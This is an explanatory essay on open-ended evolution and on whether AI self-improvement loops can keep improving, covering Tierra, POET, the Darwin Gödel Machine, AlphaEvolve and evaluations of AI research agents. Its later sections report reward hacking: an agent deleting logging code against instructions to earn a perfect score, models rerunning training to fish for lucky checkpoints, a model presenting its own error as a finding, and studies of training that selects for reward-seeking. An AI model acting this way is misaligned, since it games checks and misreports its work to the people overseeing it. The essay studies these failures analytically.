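Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. The system produces a series of artifacts, X₁, X₂ and so on, which could be networks saved during a search. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, X_T, with an error of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, where E stands for the average over chance:

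- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that, whatever the observer has seen so far, some later artifact will be harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always makes a later artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random noise is not novel, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise and later pictures are no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the pictures stay surprising, but earlier channels do not help to predict later ones, so learnability fails. A score that rises by exactly one point per generation is not novel either, because an observer can learn to predict every later value. The bacteria's average fitness has a similar problem, since a curve fitted to the first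 20,000 generations predicted much of what followed. The ability to use citrate would have been much harder to predict.

Whether a search counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs new but cannot learn from them. An engineering student can find them both new and learnable. An alien who already knows everything about aircraft would find nothing new in them.

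Whether a search counts as open-ended also depends on how the observer measures error. Suppose a network's weights drift freely, as in an evolution strategy on a flat fitness landscape, and the observer measures error as the squared distance between weights. The best prediction of the weights at generation T is their current value at generation t, with an expected error of α²d(T − t)/N. This error grows with T and shrinks as t gets closer to T, so pure drift meets both conditions even if the network's behaviour never changes. Hughes and colleagues leave it to the observer to choose an error that captures what is interesting. For a search over weights, that error should compare the networks' behaviour.

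### Tierra's long runs

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) set out to create open-ended evolution in Tierra, a system of self-copying programs. The first program had 80 instructions and could only reproduce. Parasites, hyper-parasites, immunity to parasites, cooperation and cheating all evolved from it without Ray designing them.

Ray's *Macro-Evolution* describes runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions in which larger programs had no built-in advantage or disadvantage. Most programs stayed 80 to 90 instructions long for 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions of running time. Then, within another one or two million instructions of running time, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. The dominant sizes kept changing after that, with long quiet periods broken by upheavals, but Ray had not seen a community move to a substantially larger or smaller range.

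Tierra therefore kept changing, but it may have run out of new ways for programs to interact. According to Ray (1995), parasites had generally died out by the halfway point of runs with higher mutation rates. They disappeared once the other programs had become very compact, but survived throughout a run with lower mutation rates. Maley argues that, after the first parasites, most innovations replaced existing programs without opening up unused resources, so the population changed without becoming more diverse. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra did not show unbounded activity. According to *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, adaptive success in Evita, a similar system, grew at first and then quickly levelled off.

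One possible defence is that the runs were too small. In the 1991 experiments, Tierra's memory usually held 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 programs of the original length but only 75 to 150 of the longer kind. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* discusses this explanation for such systems in general, but also gives reasons to blame their design. Tierra's record is good evidence that competition can produce unplanned strategies quickly, but not that it keeps doing so. One run that favoured large programs evolved some with more than 23,000 instructions, but their length doesn't show that they could do more.

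### Does a fixed score rule out open-endedness?

Ray had already described simulations with predefined genes and fitness functions as "dead ended". In *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, Channon (1996) gives a fuller argument. A fitness function contains its designer's guess about what makes a good candidate, and selection keeps whatever fits that guess. Nobody understands intelligence well enough to specify it, so a search for intelligence should let candidates succeed or fail through their interactions with each other and their surroundings.

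His example is a 1987 simulation by Sannier and Goodman, in which two food-growing areas had their summers at different times. Some individuals became farmers and stayed in one area, while others became nomads and travelled between the two. Nobody had specified either way of life. An area produced less food if nobody had eaten there in the previous season. The farmers prevented this, which created an opportunity for the nomads, who could not survive alone.

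Channon argues that evolution without a fitness function would serve this purpose well, but he does not say that a fixed score makes open-endedness impossible. To conclude that, one must also assume that a search can exhaust everything the score rewards.

A system scored on a broad range of tasks can keep improving for longer. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. AdA kept gaining new abilities, but its progress began to level off after about a month of training, so they describe it as open-ended with a time horizon of one month. Larger agents and more tasks both led to wider abilities, which suggests that network size and the range of tasks had limited progress.

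A score can also measure performance against rivals. AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human Go players, improved by playing against itself. The rule for winning stayed the same while its opponents became stronger. Two equally good players each win about half their games against each other at any level of skill, so progress may show only in games against saved earlier versions. Skill at Go still has a limit, because the game has finitely many positions and nobody can improve on perfect play.

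POET, which Wang and colleagues described in 2019, lets the tasks themselves evolve. It works as follows:

1. It pairs each agent with its own environment, such as a stretch of terrain, and trains the agent there.
2. It mutates the environments slightly and looks for challenging ones on which the agents perform very differently.
3. From time to time, it transfers agents to other environments, so that a skill learned in one can help in another.

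Hughes and colleagues report that after billions of steps, POET's agents could solve environments that agents trained directly on them could not. Each mutation is small, so an environment's ancestors help predict its features, which makes the series of environments learnable as well as new. But POET must level off once its agents can solve every terrain that its environment encoding can represent.

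Broad, relative and evolving scores therefore all weaken the argument against fitness functions, but in these examples another part of the system eventually limits progress. Removing the fitness function does not solve this problem. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) reports that when Avida's self-copying programs evolve in a single niche, their information about the environment rises and then levels off at the most the niche can supply. The range of problems a system can generate appears to matter more than whether it has an explicit fitness function.

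Changing problems are not enough if they make earlier solutions useless. Stout and Spector, whom Channon quotes, tried and failed to build simple systems that would pass the activity test. They concluded that new innovations must always be necessary and possible while earlier ones stay useful, and they doubted that any simple fitness function could achieve both. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) supports the need for change with simulations of cellular automata, grids whose cells follow local rules. It compared three ways of varying the rules, and only letting them depend on the system's own state kept producing open-ended behaviour as the systems grew. The study counted behaviour as open-ended if its patterns did not repeat and did not occur in isolated systems, so it did not test whether the patterns were useful.

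### What to measure, and for how long

1. Define a new behaviour before the run starts, using a fixed set of inputs and a fixed measure of difference. Changing the definition later can change the result. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found that even the ranking of mutant microbes can depend on whether fitness is measured per generation or per growth cycle.

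2. Save networks regularly, along with the tasks or opponents they faced.

3. Measure the score at generations 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. Under a power law, each doubling eventually brings the same percentage gain, while under a ceiling the gains shrink towards zero. In the fitted curves for *E. coli*, going from 15,000 to 30,000 generations and then to 60,000 brings gains of 6.7% and 6.8% under the power law, but 4.5% and 2.6% under the ceiling. Fitting both curves to the first third of a run and predicting the rest is a stronger test than fitting them to all of it.

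4. Count the new behaviours that persist, and compare the count with a neutral shadow that is regularly reset to the real population.

5. Check whether later abilities build on earlier ones by removing an earlier ability and testing the later network again. Activity statistics cannot show this.

6. Train a predictor on the first part of the record and test it on later behaviour, then repeat with a longer history. Behaviour further ahead should be harder to predict, and the longer history should help.

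7. List the limits on population size, network size and the range of tasks. If progress levels off, raise one limit at a time and see whether it resumes.

8. Continue for several times as long as the longest quiet period in earlier runs. Tierra's first quiet period ended after 178 million instructions in one run and 1.44 billion in another, so stopping every run at one billion would have missed the change in some of them.

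9. Repeat the run with different random seeds, and report the failures and the time horizon with the result. "New behaviours were still appearing after 60,000 generations in 15 of 20 runs" is a claim that a record can support. No finite record can show that they will never stop.

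## Judging claims that AI self-improvement will be open-ended

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system changes itself or its successor, and the changed system makes the next change. In an ordinary search over network weights, the program that mutates and selects the networks stays the same throughout the run. People who expect self-improving AI systems to avoid the failures of evolved weights can correctly point out that the system making the changes also improves, and that it can reason about a change before making it.

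### The claim and its critics

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

The argument shows that the first machine could build a better successor, but a long series of improvements can still add up to very little. If the gains start at 10% and halve each time, the total never exceeds about 21%. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers explicitly stated the missing premise, that each gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He listed diminishing returns and limits on possible intelligence among the reasons the premise might fail.

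AI companies now treat the first part of Good's argument as an engineering plan. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, note that leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the research intern he had wanted. These statements are about when AI will do AI research, and they do not imply that progress will never stop.

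Critics reply that research gets harder as it advances. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2017 that science is already a self-improving system, since its results include better tools for doing science, yet its progress has stayed roughly steady while the resources spent on it have grown enormously. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reported in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

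Those figures describe human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. If AI systems did the research, better software would also mean more or better researchers, so the outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the research gets harder.

### Stopping, height and speed

A simple model helps to separate three questions: whether progress ever stops, how high it gets first, and how fast it goes. Let S be the quality of AI software, with S = 1 at the start, and let E be the research effort. The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation of this form in 1995 to describe human research:

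dS/dt = E^λ · S^(1 − β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and effort grows in proportion to S, then E = S and the equation becomes dS/dt = S^(1 + λ − β). With time in years and an initial growth rate of 100% a year, it gives:

| λ − β | Years to S = 10 | Years to S = 100 | Years to S = 1,000 |
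|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| +0.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

In the first row, S = (1 + t/2)², so S keeps growing but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. In the second row, S grows exponentially. In the third, S becomes infinite after two years, so the model must break down before then.

All three versions improve without limit, but one takes more than 30 times as long as another to bring S to 1,000. If some limit kept S below 1,000 in every version, and human researchers were at 10, even the slowest version would still pass them in a little over four years. So whether a loop is open-ended is a poor guide to whether it will overtake people.

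The real exponents are uncertain, and research also needs computers for experiments. If a hardware shortage made effort grow only as √S, the exponent would become 1 + λ/2 − β, and explosive growth would require λ to be more than twice β. A loop could then improve its software at every step and still slow down.

### Loops that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, applies evolutionary search to a coding agent. The agent consists of a language model with fixed weights and a program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Only the program evolves:

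1. The search picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model examines the parent's failures on programming tasks and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the change, and the search tests the new agent.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

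After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had acquired better editing tools and learned to generate several solutions and choose among them. Versions of the system did worse if they lacked the archive or if the agent making the edits did not itself improve.

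These gains are large, but the language model itself did not change. The loop made better use of the model's existing abilities, and at some point better tools will no longer make up for what the model cannot do.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, also evolves code. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic scoring function, Gemini language models propose edits, and a database keeps a varied set of good programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the record based on Strassen's 1969 method. On about 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result on roughly 75% and improved on it on 20%.

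AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to make one of the calculations in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. If every new model brought another 1% saving, halving the training time would take 69 models. A single result does not establish a trend, and later savings could be larger, but the feedback in this case was too weak to drive rapid growth.

By 2026 agents were training models as well as editing programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks. Each agent has 12 hours, a few sample problems and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing. The agent chooses a design, trains a model and submits it for testing on a machine without internet access. Stronger agents reliably produced better models when they had more money. In 28% of attempts, agents trained new parts for an existing model or built a whole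 model from scratch.

The agents trained separate models for particular tasks, such as generating screenshots. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presents this as AI spending money to improve itself, but it would be self-improvement only if a model trained this way became the next agent and did the job better.

### Can AI systems invent better training methods?

A self-improvement loop needs new methods as well as competent engineering. Owen and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, used InnovationEval to test whether AI models can invent such methods. Two models had to invent a technique that would match SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), a recent human discovery they had not seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

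GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. Its method also slowed training, and correcting for running time reduced the legitimate part of the gain to 15%. Even this seems to have come from methods already available to the model. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on text about SDPO did better but still did not match the original result.

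The test is demanding, because SDPO was chosen after it had already succeeded, and many human attempts to invent a training method also fail. The test also covers only one discovery. Even so, the newer models' results suggest that carrying out a research idea is itself an obstacle.

Epoch also tested models on its own staff's tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

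A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The models often reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans. However, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than the leading models had scored in October. That is very fast progress if the two rounds of testing are comparable.

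Latent Space judged GPT-6 Astra more favourably, calling it a fully capable AI engineer after using more than 20 billion tokens on practical work. The two assessments are compatible if engineering tasks usually have clearer goals than research does. A self-improvement loop could automate most of its engineering and still need people to choose directions and interpret results.

### Gamed scores and the traits that spread

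A self-improvement loop can select systems that raise their scores without becoming better. This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine when its creators tried to stop agents from inventing records of tests they had never run. They scored the agents using special markers in the logs. One agent deleted the code that produced the markers and received a perfect score, although it had instructions to leave that code alone.

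Both models in InnovationEval inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by chance, the best will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A self-improvement loop that adopted the best run would record a gain but start the next round no better than before.

A designer with foresight can anticipate such errors, which random mutation cannot do. It can rerun the winner with new random seeds or reserve a test that plays no part in selection. But an AI researcher can also look for loopholes deliberately, whereas Krčah's toppling creatures found theirs by accident. In the transcripts that Owen and Bye examined, both models recognised that the extra runs would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

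Whether foresight helps therefore depends on the system's goals, which training also shapes. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

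Suppose a model trains on 10,000 attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own loophole. A habit that exploits one loophole can earn reward in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts cover 100 kinds of task instead, that habit can earn reward in only 100. A general habit of working out what the scorer rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so greater variety gives it an advantage over narrower habits. Honest problem-solving gains the same advantage because it is also general.

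*Physics of RL* gives a similar result for a toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking thoughts dominant even if they are very rare at first. The rarer they are at first, the more variety this takes, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Experiments on real models have had conflicting results. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of the model o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to reproduce this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. This was a small project for a training course, and the two models and their training differ. The theory explains how a loop could select for reward-seeking,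 but it is still unclear how often ordinary training does so.

### Inherited parts and drift

Useless parts will accumulate in a self-improvement loop if each version is an edited copy of the last and removing old parts brings no reward. Software projects already have this problem. A programmer can delete a part or rewrite the whole program, which Krčah's mutations could not do. Researchers check for idle weight changes by removing them and retesting the system, and the same method works for code.

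This is much harder when the system improves through its weights, since nobody can read them well enough to rewrite a large network by hand. Training a successor from random weights discards the old weights, but the old model's traits can still pass to the successor through the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model. A loop in which each model writes training data for the next could therefore pass on habits that nobody selected.

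Learning from a predecessor's output can also cause drift. Take a very simple model that estimates the average of some quantity from M examples with variance σ². It then generates M new examples, and its successor learns only from those. Each round adds an independent error with variance σ²/M, so after n rounds the variance of the total error is:

nσ²/M

This is a random walk, like the movement of weights that do not affect fitness. Rare cases can also disappear. If an event has a probability of one in 1,000, a set of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance of not including it, and a successor trained on that set will not generate it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models repeatedly trained on their predecessors' text lose rare material first and eventually produce nonsense, which they called model collapse.

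Keeping the old data prevents most of the damage. In round n, the new examples then make up only 1/n of the total, so they add an error with variance σ²/(Mn²). Over any number of rounds, the sum stays below:

(σ²/M)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6)(σ²/M) ≈ 1.64σ²/M

Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression in 2024 and found that accumulating data also prevented collapse in language models. Model collapse is therefore a weak argument that self-improvement must fail, because a designer can avoid it by keeping human data. But limiting the error does not produce improvement, so the loop also needs some way to select better outputs.

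Drift in untested abilities is harder to prevent, because a designer can protect only the skills that someone has thought to test.

### Dead ends and early failures

A self-improvement loop can get stuck if it keeps only changes that help immediately. In Autoresearch, a program Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the result improves. The agent proposes much better changes than random mutation would, but this is still hill-climbing, so it can get stuck at a fitness valley, where results must get worse before they can improve further. It also rejects methods that help only in longer training.

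Planning should make fitness valleys easier to cross, because a designer can predict that a temporary loss will lead to a later gain. The results so far are mixed. In InnovationEval, Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, a method already known to work, but gave up after several negative experiments. The models in Hong's tests settled for their first attempt, which also keeps a model from crossing a valley, because a better approach may give worse results at first.

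The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents in its archive as possible parents, so it doesn't rely on foresight alone. Some ancestors of its best agent scored lower than their own parents. Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues described a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, later in 2025. They found that an agent's own score was a poor predictor of how good its descendants would become, so their program chooses parents by their descendants' results. This reduces the risk of discarding a promising line, but the search must test more agents before it can judge an ancestor.

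### Fixed points when a model judges itself

In self-training, the model usually generates answers, keeps the ones it rates as good, and trains on those. Suppose it answers a problem correctly with probability p, and keeps correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If training makes the model reproduce the mixture it kept, the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), are multiplied by a/b each round.

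With a/b = 2, a model that starts at 50% rises to 67%, 80% and 89%. With a/b = ½, the model rates its own mistake as more convincing than the right answer, and it falls to 33%, 20% and 11%. When a = b, nothing changes. The fixed points are 0 and 1, as with the network that squares its own weight, but here the judge determines which is stable.

Now suppose the model judges well on 70% of problems and badly on the other 30%, and starts at 50% accuracy on all of them. Its average accuracy rises to 56.7%, then 62.0%, then 65.6%, and eventually levels off at 70%. The training still works as designed, but average accuracy can't pass 70% unless the model gets better at judging. The loop might produce that improvement if judging improves along with answering.

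In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta tested self-improvement with a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model that graded its own answers. Another AI model judged the results against GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4% over three successive versions. The answers also more than doubled in average length, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for long answers. Three versions are too few to show where the process would level off.

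Yuda Song and colleagues measured the limit more directly in the same year. They compared the quality of a model's answers before and after it filtered them using its own judgement, and called the difference the generation-verification gap. Under repeated self-training, this gap closed after two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, which left the filter with less to choose from, just as a genetic algorithm stalls when its population loses diversity.

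A self-improving model is more likely to stall if it prefers its own output to better human work, because outside ideas then no longer influence it. An independent checker can help by supplying information the model lacks, and people can provide new problems when the model has exhausted the old ones. Neither remedy is available where telling good work from bad is impractical.

### Mathematics and its reliable checker

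In mathematics, software can check an answer even when the method that produced it is unreliable. A proof assistant such as Lean tests every logical step, so a proof that passes is correct, provided the formal statement matches the intended claim. Less strict checkers are less reliable. When Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in 2025, it sometimes exploited gaps in their scoring programs, such as a condition tested only at selected points.

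The most relevant recent result concerns two standard problems in computer science. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. In all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the task is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. After decades of work, many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

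Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead, producing 16 million tokens without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the work. A model certified the main results in Lean after the paper was complete, so the proof checker did not guide the search as a fitness function would.

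This discovery weakens the argument that progress will level off if it reuses old ideas. The algorithm modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Combining these old parts in a new way refuted two central hypotheses and, through known links, produced faster algorithms for many other problems. Such links let one discovery contribute to later ones, which unrelated successes would not do.

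The result also shows that a designer with foresight can remove inherited complexity by replacing a whole approach. Six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM with integers. It avoids the matrix multiplication central to Claude's algorithm, and the whole solution takes about five pages. Deleting parts of Claude's algorithm one at a time would not have produced it, because that algorithm needed the matrix multiplication to work.

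The long stagnation was thus poor evidence of where the limit lay. Any algorithm for 3SUM has to read all n numbers, so the exponent cannot fall below 1, but it could still fall far below 1.9992. The practical gain so far is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new algorithm would save less than 2% even if it had no extra overhead.

A faster algorithm for 3SUM does not by itself make Claude a better mathematician, so the discovery is evidence of ability but not yet of a self-improvement loop. Training Claude on checked proofs could close the loop, and the proof checker would stay reliable however capable Claude became. But the checker would accept a correct proof of something trivial as readily as one that overturned a decades-old hypothesis, so the loop would need another way to choose problems worth solving.
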